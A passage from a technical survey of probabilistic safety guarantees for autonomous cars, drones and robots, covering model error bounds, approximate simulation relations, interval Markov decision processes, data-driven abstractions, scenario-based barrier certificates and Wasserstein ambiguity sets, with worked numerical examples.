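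A small average error can also hide events that the model wrongly gives zero probability. If none of the 300 pedestrians in a recording ran, a model fitted to them may give running zero probability. The total variation distance reflects only how often people run, perhaps 10⁻⁴ per step, which looks negligible. But a policy designed with this model need not leave room for a runner, so each runner may cause a failure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises such errors more heavily. It averages the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability, so it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any event that can happen. However, an engineer can notice this only after learning that the event is possible.

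Errors can also repeat because the model is wrong about one person. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand runs all the way to the lane and the others never run. A model that draws each person's pace independently in every step, with a 0.1% chance of running, gets the overall share of running steps right. But the runner in the earlier example, who covered 6 m in two seconds, had to run for 20 steps in a row. The true probability of this is 10⁻³, while the model's is 10⁻⁶⁰. After the first step, the model's probability of running is off by 0.999 in every step for the runner and by 0.001 for everyone else, so the average error across all pedestrians is only 0.002. Including each person's pace in the state would remove this error.

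### When errors fade and when they multiply

Total variation distance takes no account of how far apart two outcomes are. If the model puts the car 1 mm from where it really is, the two are simply in different states. For errors in the physics, it often makes more sense to measure the gap between the model and the real machine in metres. Suppose that each step multiplies an existing gap by at most L, and that the model error adds at most c:

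gap(k+1) ≤ L·gap(k) + c.

L is called a Lipschitz constant. If it is below 1, the system gradually forgets old errors. As Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, point out, a gap that starts below c/(1 − L) then stays below it forever. If L is above 1, the gap can grow exponentially. With an error of 1 cm per step and no gap at the start, the largest possible gaps are:

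| L | After 10 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 60 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 30 m |

The car keeping to its lane has L = 0.9, because the steering removes a tenth of any offset in each step. Without steering, L would be 1. A trailer in reverse has L above 1, because any angle between it and the car tends to grow until the driver corrects it.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the multi-step error of learned models in terms of their one-step error and Lipschitz constants, for a fixed sequence of actions. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, the bound depends on the smaller of the real system's constant and the learned model's. A designer can therefore slow the growth of the error by forcing the learned model to have a small constant. This involves a trade-off, presumably because a model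 that is too smooth fits the real system less well at each step.

### A drone that tilts too slowly

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moves sideways by tilting. Rabiei and colleagues train its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation, on a simplified model that ignores how the drone tilts. The policy requests a tilt, and the simplified drone has it at once. On the full model, a low-level controller has to bring the drone to the requested tilt, which takes time. Their theorem states that the full system stays safe for T steps with probability at least

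1 − ε − K·(e₀ + β·D)/(1 − α).

- ε is the failure bound on the simplified model.
- e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start, meaning the gap between the requested and the actual tilt.
- α, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of the tracking error that remains after one step.
- D limits the total change in the requested tilt that is expected over the run, and β is the tracking error that each unit of change adds.
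- K converts tracking error into total variation distance: an error of e makes the one-step distance at most K·e.

The formula combines the sum of one-step errors with the fading gap. An initial tracking error of e₀ contributes e₀ in the first step, αe₀ in the second and so on, for a total of at most e₀/(1 − α). The gap created by each later change in the request fades in the same way.

Suppose K is 0.001 per degree, e₀ is zero, β is 1 and the requested tilt changes by 20 degrees in total. A controller with α = 0.5 reduces safety by 4 percentage points, and a slower one with α = 0.9 reduces it by 20. The horizon T does not appear in the formula, but if the policy keeps changing the requested tilt, D grows with T and the loss is again linear in T.

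In the experiment, a simulated 1 kg drone had to fly to a point on the edge of its safe set, with a failure tolerance of 2.5%. Rabiei and colleagues varied how quickly the low-level controller responds (a natural frequency of 2 to 12 rad/s) and how strongly it damps overshoot (a damping ratio of 0.2 to 1.0). They flew the drone from 100 starting points for each pair of settings. It left the safe set only when the frequency was 5 rad/s or less and the damping ratio was 0.6 or less. The tracking error was also highest at these settings.

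This is good evidence that tracking matters, but it hardly tests the theorem. Rabiei and colleagues do not calculate the bound for their drone, and I doubt they could, because the simulated equations contain no noise. Without noise, different tilts always lead to different velocities, so the total variation distance is 1 however close the tilts are, and no finite K exists. The training condition was also weaker than the theorem's. It limited the discounted share of time spent outside the safe set to 2.5%, whereas the theorem requires the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most 0.025.

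### Carrying a proof from one model to another

An approximate simulation relation allows for errors in both distance and probability. The version that Haesaert and colleagues introduced is a set of matching pairs, each consisting of a state of a simple model and a state of a detailed one. It has two tolerances, a distance d and a probability η, and three conditions:

- The two starting states match.
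- In any matching pair, the quantities that matter for the task differ by at most d.
- For every matching pair and every action in the simple model, the detailed model has an action after which the next states match again with probability at least 1 − η.

If both tolerances are zero, the relation is exact. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) calls a relation that works in both directions a bisimulation. If only identical states match, the third condition just requires the total variation distance to be at most η.

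*Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (Haesaert and Soudjani, 2018) uses the relation to extend a safety proof from the simple model to the detailed system. The engineer shrinks the safe set by d on every side and proves that the simple model stays in the smaller set with probability p. There is then a policy that keeps the detailed system in the original safe set with probability at least p − (1 − (1 − η)ᵀ), or roughly p − ηT.

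Suppose the model omits a side wind that pushes the car by up to 1 cm per step. The gap between the model and the car never exceeds 10 cm, so d is 10 cm and η is zero. The engineer has to prove that the modelled car stays within 90 cm of the lane's centre instead of 1 m. With the barrier function B = (y/0.9)², the failure bound over 100 steps rises from 2% to 2.5%. Using total variation distance for the same wind gives a much weaker bound. A 1 cm shift in a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1 cm gives a distance of 0.38, so ηT exceeds 1 after three steps.

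The tolerances can still weaken the guarantee a lot. Haesaert and Soudjani reduced a model with three state variables to one, with d = 1.23 and η = 0.03, in an example they illustrate with one car following another. The task was to bring a quantity between −2 and 2 and keep it there for a few steps. Shrinking this range by d at each end leaves only −0.77 to 0.77, and with η = 0.03 the loss over 60 steps would be 84%. The tolerances were smaller for a robot that delivers a package among obstacles, where they only divided the space into cells. The robot could cancel the gap from the previous step, which gave η = 0 and d = 0.6 in an area 20 units wide.

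For tasks that end when the machine reaches a goal, they also prove a better bound: the loss is at most η times the mean number of steps to the goal. If a trip takes 60 steps on average but may take up to 1,000, then for η = 10⁻⁴ the bound is 0.6% instead of almost 10%. Errors after the machine arrives don't count. The bound is only useful if the machine is certain to reach either the goal or a state from which it can never reach the goal, because otherwise the mean is infinite.

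*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) defines such relations for systems made of connected parts, which could help when several machines each have their own model. But all of these relations connect one model to another. Nobody can check the third condition for every state of a real street, so the η between the most detailed model and the world must come from data or assumptions.

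A separate allowance for accumulated error can become very conservative over long horizons. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each transition probability a range and plans for the worst values within those ranges.

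## Proofs that hold for a range of transition probabilities

The allowance ηT is the same whether model errors are harmless or dangerous. A finer method gives each transition its own range of probabilities and computes the highest failure probability that the ranges permit, so an error raises this bound only as far as it can make failure more likely.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval Markov decision process is a finite Markov decision process that gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of an exact value. The probability distributions within these limits form an ambiguity set, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Interval models belong to the family of robust Markov decision processes, which also includes models with ambiguity sets of other shapes, such as all distributions within a certain distance of the recorded data.

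The analysis treats the problem as a game. In each step the policy picks an action, and then an imaginary adversary picks the allowed distribution that makes failure most likely. The adversary serves only to find the worst case, and the analysis doesn't assume that anyone at the crossing is hostile.

### Robust value iteration

Let V(k, s) be the highest failure probability that the adversary can force within k steps from state s when the policy plays as well as possible. With no steps left, V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state gets its next value from

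V(k+1, s) = min over actions of [ max over allowed distributions p of Σ p(s′)·V(k, s′) ].

The maximum looks hard to compute, because there are infinitely many allowed distributions, but a simple procedure finds it exactly:

1. Rank the possible next states from worst to best by their failure values.
2. Give every next state the lower limit of its range.
3. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and filling each one up to its upper limit, until the total is 1.
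4. Take the expected failure value under this distribution.

The computer does this for every action and keeps the action with the lowest result. It repeats this for every state before moving on to the next step.

Suppose the car is rolling towards the crossing and its next state will be "clear", "near miss" or "collision". A near miss has a failure value of 0.1, meaning that the probability of it turning into a collision in the remaining steps is at most 0.1.

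| Next state | Failure value | Range | Point estimate | Worst allowed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Near miss | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.09 |
| Clear | 0 | 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The lower limits assign 0.9 to "clear" and nothing to the other outcomes, which leaves 0.1 to assign. "Collision" is first and gets its upper limit of 0.01. "Near miss" gets the remaining 0.09, just under its upper limit of 0.1. The expected failure value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.019. The point estimate gives 0.001 + 0.0049 = 0.0059, less than a third of that.

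A flat allowance would have given an even larger figure. The worst allowed distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the point estimate, and adding that distance to 0.0059 gives about 0.056. The ranges give a lower figure because most of the uncertain probability can go only to near misses, which are usually harmless.

The ranges can also change which action is best. Suppose that braking harder makes collisions rarer but startles people, so that near misses become more common. If the car brakes harder, the probability of a collision is estimated at 0.0005 and is at most 0.002, the probability of a near miss is estimated at 0.0795 and is at most 0.15, and the probability of "clear" is at least 0.85. Rolling on is better by the point estimates (0.0059 against 0.0085), so a policy based on them rolls on. Braking harder is better in the worst allowed case (0.0168 against 0.019),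 so a robust policy brakes harder.

### From a continuous system to cells

A car has infinitely many states. To get a finite model, engineers cut the relevant region of the state space into cells, usually boxes, and treat each cell as one state. Everything outside the region becomes one more state, which counts as a failure. The probability range for a transition out of a cell must hold for every starting point in that cell, including untested ones.

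In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) compute such ranges without knowing the equations of motion or the noise distribution. They need only recorded transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and an upper bound L on the system's Lipschitz constant. As before, L limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two states under the same disturbance.

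For the car in its lane, L = 0.9. We divide the lane into cells 10 cm wide. In one recorded transition, the car moves from an offset of 25 cm, the middle of the cell from 20 to 30 cm, to an offset of 23 cm. Every point in that cell is at most 5 cm from the middle, so with the same gust, a car starting anywhere in the cell would have ended within 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 cm of 23 cm, or between 18.5 and 27.5 cm. This interval overlaps two cells, so the transition could lead to either cell, but neither is certain.

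The program then counts the transitions that certainly lead to a given cell and those that may lead to it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 transitions, these counts are 700 and 900. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns them into a range of about 67% to 92% for the probability of reaching the cell, with 95% confidence. More samples would bring the limits closer to 70% and 90%, but only smaller cells can narrow the gap between those two figures.

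All the ranges have to be correct at once, so each one gets an equal share of the permitted probability of error. This widens the ranges less than one might expect. If none of 1,000 transitions could have led to a certain cell, the upper limit on the probability of reaching it is 0.76% at 99.9% confidence. If a million ranges must all hold with 99.9% confidence, the limit rises to 2.1%.

If every range contains the true probability, the adversary could choose the true probabilities, so the real system's failure probability is at most the computed value. Like the guarantee from 300 recorded pedestrians, this result has two parts. Value iteration gives the bound on the failure probability, and the sampling gives the confidence that the bound holds.

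Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach a parking space through a small maze. They used 200 million transitions, 144 cells and 121 combinations of speed and steering angle. Building the model took 72 minutes, and computing the policy took less than a second. The result was vacuous with the original cells but became useful when they divided each starting cell into nine smaller ones, which shrank the region around each recorded outcome and let the car steer differently in different parts of a cell. That left about 1,300 transitions for each small cell and control input. A real car recording ten transitions a second would need about 230 days of driving to collect all 200 million.

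### Unknown parameters

Ranges can also account for uncertainty about a fixed quantity, such as the mass of the drone in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*. For each sampled gust, Badings and colleagues compute a box that contains the next state for every mass the drone might have. They then count the boxes that lie inside each cell and those that touch it. The probabilities depend on how the gusts are spread, and larger boxes make the ranges wider.

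Their test compared a controller that allowed for the whole range of masses with one that skipped this step and assumed 1 kg. The drone had to reach a target position within 12 time steps while staying below a speed limit, and the noise was almost zero so that only the mass mattered. When the true mass was at the edge of the range, the second controller's probability of success was lower than guaranteed from 6% of the starting states. The first controller met its guarantee from all of them, even for masses well outside the range, which suggests that the guarantee was conservative. Both models had 480 cells, and the whole computation took about three seconds.

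### Bounds, samples and run times

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turns the sampling method into a general software tool. The tool takes a task, a Lipschitz bound and a simulator that can restart from any state, and returns a policy with a guarantee.

A cell that no sample reached still has an upper limit above zero on its probability. With 1,000 cells and a limit of 2.1% each, the adversary could send a large share of the probability to cells that the system never visits. DARSY therefore uses a small first batch of samples to find the cells that an action plausibly leads to. It then uses an independent second batch to calculate a range for each of those cells and a single upper limit on the probability of landing in any other cell, which it counts as a failure.

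Badings and colleagues ran DARSY on a laptop on 13 benchmarks with up to four state variables, with a confidence of 99.9%. The table gives the failure bounds for six of them, where failure includes not reaching the goal. The sample sizes are per cell and action.

| Task | State variables | Cells | Bound, 1,000 samples | Bound, 10,000 samples | Bound, 100,000 samples | Time to build the largest model |
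|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of two rooms | 2 | 144 | 23.2% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.4 s |
| Temperature of three rooms | 3 | 1,728 | 28.8% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 44 s |
| Temperature of four rooms | 4 | 20,736 | 38.3% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 23 min |
| Steering a vehicle to a goal | 3 | 127,500 | 64.4% | 8.2% | 0.9% | 55 min |
| Weak car climbing a hill | 2 | 250,500 | 94.5% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 17 min |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 2 | 40,200 | 100% | 100% | 37.8% | 4 min |

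The bounds are valid but can be far above the true failure probability. The car reached the top of the hill in all 1,000 simulated runs, even under the policy with a failure bound of 94.5%. This task takes many steps, and the adversary gains a little in each. The pendulum with 100,000 samples also succeeded in every simulated run, despite a failure bound of 37.8%.

The amount of data is the larger obstacle. The last bound for the hill-climbing car uses 75 billion transitions, which would take about 240 years to record at ten a second. DARSY generates them with a simulator, starting each one at the centre of a cell. In principle the method also works on recordings of a real machine, but a guarantee based on simulated data applies only to the simulator, and any difference between the simulator and the world remains as model error.

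### An adversary with too much freedom

Robust value iteration solves each step separately, so the adversary may choose new probabilities every time the system returns to the same state. This is too pessimistic for a parameter that never changes. Suppose a drone carries either a light or a heavy parcel and crashes only if one gust pushes it down and the next blows it sideways. The probabilities of these two events are 1% and 10% with the light parcel, and 10% and 1% with the heavy one, so the drone crashes with a probability of 0.1% either way. The interval model only bounds each probability between 1% and 10%, so the adversary can choose 10% for both, which gives a crash probability of 1%, ten times the true figure.

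The bound remains valid because the adversary can keep the same parcel throughout. Letting the adversary switch doesn't loosen the bound if one value is the worst in every state. This is true of the car whose brakes deliver a fixed force, since a heavier car always takes longer to stop. With two parcels, an engineer can also test a given policy against each parcel separately and keep the larger result. This is harder when the mass can take any value in a range.

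The adversary also has too much freedom within a single step, because a separate range for each transition probability allows combinations that the system can never produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells in a row. The possible disturbances are divided into five parts, each with a probability of 1/5. The first part takes the system to cell 1 or 2, depending on where it started, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. No part is certain to lead to a particular cell, so the lower limit on each cell's probability is zero. The upper limits are 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the others. The adversary can therefore put 1/5 on cell 1 and 2/5 on each of cells 2 and 3, which leaves nothing for the other cells, although the real system ends in cell 5 or 6 with a probability of at least 1/5.

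Their remedy is a set-valued model. It keeps the probability of each part of the disturbance fixed and lets the adversary choose only among the cells to which that part may lead:

worst case = Σ (probability of the part) × (highest failure value among its cells).

If cells 1 to 3 are unsafe, the interval model gives a failure probability of 100% for this step, and the set-valued model gives 60%, because only the first three parts can reach an unsafe cell. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued model is never looser than the interval model on the same cells. In their test with a three-variable wheeled robot, the set-valued model lowered the average failure bound from 52% to 29%, while about 10% of simulated runs failed. Computing the policy took 24 minutes instead of 7. In a test on the temperature of four rooms, the average bound fell from 14% to 2.5%.

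Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that an interval model can stay less accurate than a set-valued model however small its cells are. In the example with the row of cells, suppose a finer division has 99 parts and 100 cells, of which the first 50 are unsafe. The set-valued model gives 50.5%, and the true value is between 49.5% and 50.5%. The interval model still gives 100%, because each upper limit is still about twice what it should be, so the adversary can fit all the probability into the unsafe half of the cells.

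The underlying problem is that one step can stretch a cell, making the result too wide to fit inside a single cell. Halving the cells halves both widths, so the result still overlaps more than one cell. The theorem concerns the usual method of computing the ranges, by checking which cells each outcome may touch, and another method might do better. For set-valued models, Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the bounds converge to the best achievable probability as the cells and the parts of the disturbance shrink. In a temperature-control test with one state variable, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank to within 2% after eight refinements, whereas the interval model's gap did not improve.

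These results require a known model, including the distribution of the noise, so they do not apply directly to a system known only from samples. As a partial substitute, DARSY adds probability ranges for blocks of neighbouring cells. Many outcomes that straddle two cells in a block lie entirely within the block. On most benchmarks, adding these ranges changed the bound on the probability of failure by at most a few percentage points, but it changed the bound much more on two hard ones. With 100,000 samples, the bound fell from 100% to 26% for one temperature task and from 38% to 26% for the pendulum.

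### Cells multiply with every variable

The three temperature tasks in the table divide each room's temperature into 12 intervals, so each added room multiplies the number of cells by 12. Ten variables would need 62 billion cells. A model of a crossing with one car and three pedestrians has 14 variables if it includes the car's position and speed, plus two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates for each pedestrian. With 12 intervals per variable, it would need more than a quadrillion cells.

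Splitting a system into parts can make the computation manageable. Badings and colleagues modelled a building with five rooms and five radiators, which gives ten variables. Even a two-room version ran out of memory on their coarsest grid. They therefore analysed each room separately and treated the heat from its neighbours as an unknown disturbance, limited by a temperature difference of at most 5 °C. The computation then grew only in proportion to the number of rooms, and each room took between 6 seconds and 8 minutes, depending on the grid. The drawback is that the analysis of each room must assume the worst possible disturbance from its neighbours at every moment, even if it never occurs.

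Nazeri and colleagues use factored abstractions, which keep the system whole but store its transitions more compactly. They estimate a separate set of ranges for each variable and multiply them to get the range for the probability of reaching a cell. If an action can lead to ten intervals in each of four variables, an ordinary model needs 10,000 ranges, while the factored model needs 40. With fewer ranges to estimate, each one also gets a larger share of the permitted error, so the same data give tighter limits. In tests on five systems, the guaranteed probability of success rose by up to 25 percentage points, and the models took up to 23 times less memory. However, the method doesn't reduce the number of cells, and the largest system tested had four variables.

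Multiplying the ranges is correct only if the disturbances to different variables are independent. Suppose two people are waiting at the kerb, and each has a 1% chance of stepping out in the next time step. If they are strangers who act independently, the chance that both step out is 0.01%. If they are friends who always walk together, it is 1%, and a factored model would understate it by a factor of 100. A change of coordinates can sometimes restore independence. For example, the model could describe the friends by a single shared position, but the modeller would have to notice that they are together.

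### The Lipschitz bound is an assumption

Every range computed from samples in this way also depends on the number L. If L is too small, the regions around the recorded outcomes are too small, and the program counts some transitions as certain when they are not. The resulting ranges are too narrow, and the stated confidence of 99.9% does not cover this error because it accounts only for randomness in the sampling.

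Nazeri and colleagues list several ways to obtain L. An engineer who knows the equations can calculate it. One who has a probability distribution over the possible dynamics can use statistical methods to get a confidence interval for it, and one who has only data can estimate it under further assumptions about smoothness. DARSY's benchmarks come with a precomputed bound for each simulator, so they don't show how well the method works when L has to be estimated.

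A cautious L seems easy to justify for a car or a drone in open space, but it is harder to justify one for people. Suppose a pedestrian steps out if the approaching car is more than 20 m away and waits otherwise. If the car is at 20.01 m, the pedestrian moves 20 cm in the next tenth of a second, and if it is at 19.99 m, the pedestrian stays put. A 2 cm difference in the state becomes a difference of about 20 cm, so L must be at least about 10. Pairs of distances closer to the threshold require a larger L, without limit, so no finite L exists. Variation in thresholds between pedestrians doesn't solve this, because the condition compares two states under the same random outcome, which here includes the same pedestrian. Someone estimating L from a recording with few cars near anyone's threshold would still get a small value that looks harmless.

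## Certificates when the noise distribution is known only from samples

Engineers often know how a machine moves much better than they know what disturbs it. A manufacturer can test the equations for a car's steering, but nobody has a formula for the wind and bumps on a particular street. Because the equation for the car in its lane is known, subtracting 0.9·y(k) from y(k+1) gives the shift w(k), and a computer can replay that shift from any other offset. This removes the need for separate samples from every cell and for a Lipschitz bound to connect them.

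### The scenario approach

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced the scenario approach in 2006. An engineer finds the best design that satisfies a constraint under all N recorded disturbances, and a theorem then bounds the probability that a new disturbance makes the design violate that constraint.

In the simplest case, the engineer sets one number, such as the largest shift the steering must handle, to the largest of the N recorded shifts. More than 1% of future shifts can exceed this limit only if none of the recorded shifts came from the largest 1%. For N = 300, the probability of that is at most 4.9%, as with the 300 pedestrians, although here the engineer also uses the data to set the limit.

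Now suppose the design has d adjustable numbers and the constraints are convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. At most d of the recorded disturbances then determine the best design, and removing any of the others would not change it. With confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance violates the constraint with probability at most ε if

Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

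The left-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of the N samples fall in a region of probability ε. A simpler condition is also sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + d).

For ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800 samples. Raising the confidence by reducing δ to 10⁻¹² adds fewer than 2,800 samples. Lowering the violation rate ε can require far more, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, with δ still at 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 4.8 billion samples, or 15 years of recording at ten a second. That rate is per time step, so at ten steps a second it allows one violation in about 2,800 hours, far more than the 10⁻⁹ per hour cited for aircraft.

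### Barrier functions from recorded disturbances

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find barrier functions. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for guarantees that have an error rate and a confidence level.

The adjustable numbers are the coefficients of a polynomial h. A computer looks for coefficients that make h at most zero outside the safe set and satisfy

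h(f(x, wᵢ)) ≥ γ·h(x)

for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance wᵢ, with γ between 0 and 1. The states with h(x) > 0 form the certified region. If the equations of motion are polynomials too, a technique called sum-of-squares programming can enforce the inequality for all the infinitely many states at once.

Each constraint covers every safe state, so a new disturbance that satisfies it keeps the machine in the certified region wherever in that region the machine starts. The one-step bound therefore applies again after each step, and the machine stays in the region for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

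In a test with two state variables, a barrier function that withstood every possible disturbance certified 45% of the safe set. The sampled version with ε = 0.01 certified 65%, guaranteeing, with 99.9% confidence, at least a 95% probability of staying safe for five steps. With the same ε, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% over 100 steps. Raising that to 99% over the same 100 steps would require an ε of about 0.0001, and therefore about a hundred times as many samples.

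This method gives a gust recorded once the same weight as one recorded a thousand times. It found no certified region for a model of a jet engine, even with ε = 0.99. Wu and colleagues therefore also offer a stochastic version, based on the danger function B from the earlier proofs. It requires only that the average of B over the recorded disturbances rises by no more than a set amount, with an allowance τ for the error in the average. This version produced a weak certificate for the jet engine. Its bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a single step, averaged over that set, was 48%. With a known noise distribution the bound was 47%, so almost all of the looseness came from the barrier function and only τ = 0.01 from the sampling.

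They derive three sample sizes. The scenario formula is one. Another uses the VC dimension of a family of functions, which is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. It requires

N ≥ (5/ε)·(ln(4/δ) + v·ln(40/ε)),

where v is the VC dimension, at most the number of coefficients if h is linear in them. The formula for the stochastic version uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit pure noise:

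N ≥ (U²/τ²)·(2R + √(2·ln(1/δ)))².

U limits the size of the coefficients, and R limits the size of the terms they multiply. The table compares the three for δ = 10⁻⁶, ten coefficients, and ε or τ = 0.01, with U = 8 (a value from their tests) and R = 1.

| Bound | Samples | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 4,800 | All certified states, many steps |
| VC dimension | 49,000 | One given state, one step |
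| Rademacher | 34 million | One given state, one step, average of B |

The scenario bound is by far the best where it applies, but it requires h to be linear in its coefficients. The other two also work for some families that are nonlinear in their coefficients, including certain neural networks in the Rademacher case. The stochastic version is also quick to solve, because it has one averaged constraint instead of one per sample. In the two-variable test, the optimisation took about a second, compared with 453 seconds for the scenario version at ε = 0.01.

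### Functions chosen after seeing the data

Chebyshev's inequality limits how far the sample average of a function fixed in advance is likely to be from its true average. Wu and colleagues warn that some earlier work on sampled barrier functions applied it to a function that an optimiser had selected using the same samples. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate functions, and each has a 1% chance of a misleadingly low sample average. About ten of the averages will then be misleading, and an optimiser that looks for low averages tends to pick one of them. Wu and colleagues show that this use of the inequality needs more justification, not that any earlier certificate is false. Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity provide that justification because they limit the error for all the candidates together.

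A similar difficulty arises when the samples determine the machine's actions. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, fix h in advance and use recorded disturbances to choose an action in each state. They require

Pr(h(x(k+1)) ≥ α·h(x(k))) ≥ 1 − ε,

and offer several ways to ensure it. The scenario version picks the action closest to the one the ordinary controller wants, among those that satisfy the inequality for every recorded disturbance. Another version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of limited quantities. For ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, they used 113 samples for the scenario version and 3,252 for the Hoeffding version. The figure of 113 comes from setting d = 1 in the simple formula. The robot in their simulation has three control inputs, for which the simple formula gives 153, but the exact condition needs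 only 81, so they had enough.

Their guarantee for H steps is the product of the one-step bounds. This proof seems to have a gap. The confidence for each step applies to a state fixed before the data are recorded, but after the first step the robot's state depends on actions chosen using those data. For this reason, Wu and colleagues do not extend their own one-state guarantees to many steps. The gap is harmless in the simulated example because the noise has the same effect in every state, and an error in estimating it is the same everywhere.

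In that simulation, a robot walked along a corridor 1 m wide for 20 steps. The theorem allows a failure probability of up to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and this bound holds with only 80% confidence. The robot actually failed far less often. Mestres and colleagues also tested the Hoeffding version on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree GO2, on a 3 m course with a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. They first recorded 5,000 steps of disturbances on the same course. Without a filter, or with a barrier function that ignored the noise, the robot consistently slid out of the safe set. With the new filter, it succeeded in four of five runs. The improvement looks real, but one failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 72%.

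### From many steps to all time

The bound (1 − ε)ᵏ tends to zero as k grows. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the disturbances are bounded. The engineer must know the set of all possible disturbances, and every part of that set must have positive probability, but the probabilities may be unknown.

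Under these assumptions, they prove that a machine has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can make the machine leave.

The car in its lane shows why. If no shift exceeds 10 cm, a car at the edge of the lane, 1 m from the centre, will next be at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 m from the centre, so it never leaves the lane. If shifts can reach 11 cm, a run of 23 shifts close to the maximum, all in the same direction, takes even a car at the centre out of the lane. Such a run may be extremely rare, but it has a positive probability, so it happens eventually.

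The method first computes a robust invariant set from the equations and the limits on the disturbances, without any samples. It then uses samples to find a function h that grows by a factor γ > 1 in each step until the machine reaches the invariant set. Since h has a maximum, this growth can last at most K steps, and the machine stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. In one example with ε = 0.03, the invariant set covered 10% of the safe set, while the certified region covered 87%. The guaranteed probability was 97% for states one step from the invariant set and 63% for those up to 15 steps away.

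This improves on a bound that decays to zero, but it depends heavily on the hard limit. In the lane example, the car is certain to stay forever if the largest possible shift is 10 cm, but certain to leave eventually if it is 11 cm. Samples can't establish this limit, because the largest shift observed so far is only a lower bound on it.

### Allowing for a different distribution

All these guarantees assume that future disturbances come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A Wasserstein ambiguity set relaxes this assumption by including every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, called the radius, of the recorded one. This distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. For order 1, it is the smallest possible average distance moved. For order 2, it is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance, and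 for order ∞ it is the smallest possible maximum distance.

Unlike total variation distance, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far outcomes move. If every gust pushes the car 1 cm further to the left, the distance is 1 cm for every order. The order matters for rare events. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand speeds up from 1.5 to 3 m/s and the others keep their speed. The distance is only 0.0015 m/s for order 1, but 1.5 m/s for order ∞. A small set of order ∞ therefore includes distributions in which everyone's speed changes slightly, but excludes those in which a few people start running.

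For order 1, the radius lowers the failure rate the engineer can accept in the recorded data. Suppose the radius is 1 cm and the limit on the failure rate is 5%. An adversary has to move a case with 1 m of clearance by 1 m to turn it into a collision. If the average move across all cases is at most 1 cm, the adversary can do this in at most 1% of them. The true failure rate is therefore at most 5% if no more than 4% of the recorded cases come within 1 m of a collision.

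This works for failure rates of a few per cent but not for very small ones. With the same radius of 1 cm, limiting the adversary to one case in a million would require a margin of 10 km.

With order ∞, no case moves further than the radius, so a fixed margin is enough. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use this in a safety filter that decides how long a fast controller may drive before a cautious backup takes over. For each candidate time, a computer simulates many runs with noise from the recorded distribution. It counts a run as a failure if its smallest safety margin is at most

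L·r,

where r is the radius and L limits how much the margin can change when the noise changes by one unit. The true noise differs from the simulated noise by at most r, so it can't turn any of the other runs into a failure. The filter then calculates an upper limit on the failure probability from the count and picks the latest time for which this limit is acceptable. The accepted failure rate itself stays the same, but more runs count as failures.

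The method needs noise with bounded tails. The order-∞ distance between two normal distributions with different variances is infinite, because the gap between them grows without limit in the tails.

### Results for a simple vehicle, a racing car and a jet

Cherenson and colleagues first simulated a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a car that can't stop or turn sharply, among two obstacles. They made each recorded sample by moving a true one by a distance equal to the radius, so the radius was known to be correct. The filter's choice met the required failure probability in 94% to 100% of the 100 trials for each setting, and the theorem guarantees at least 90%.

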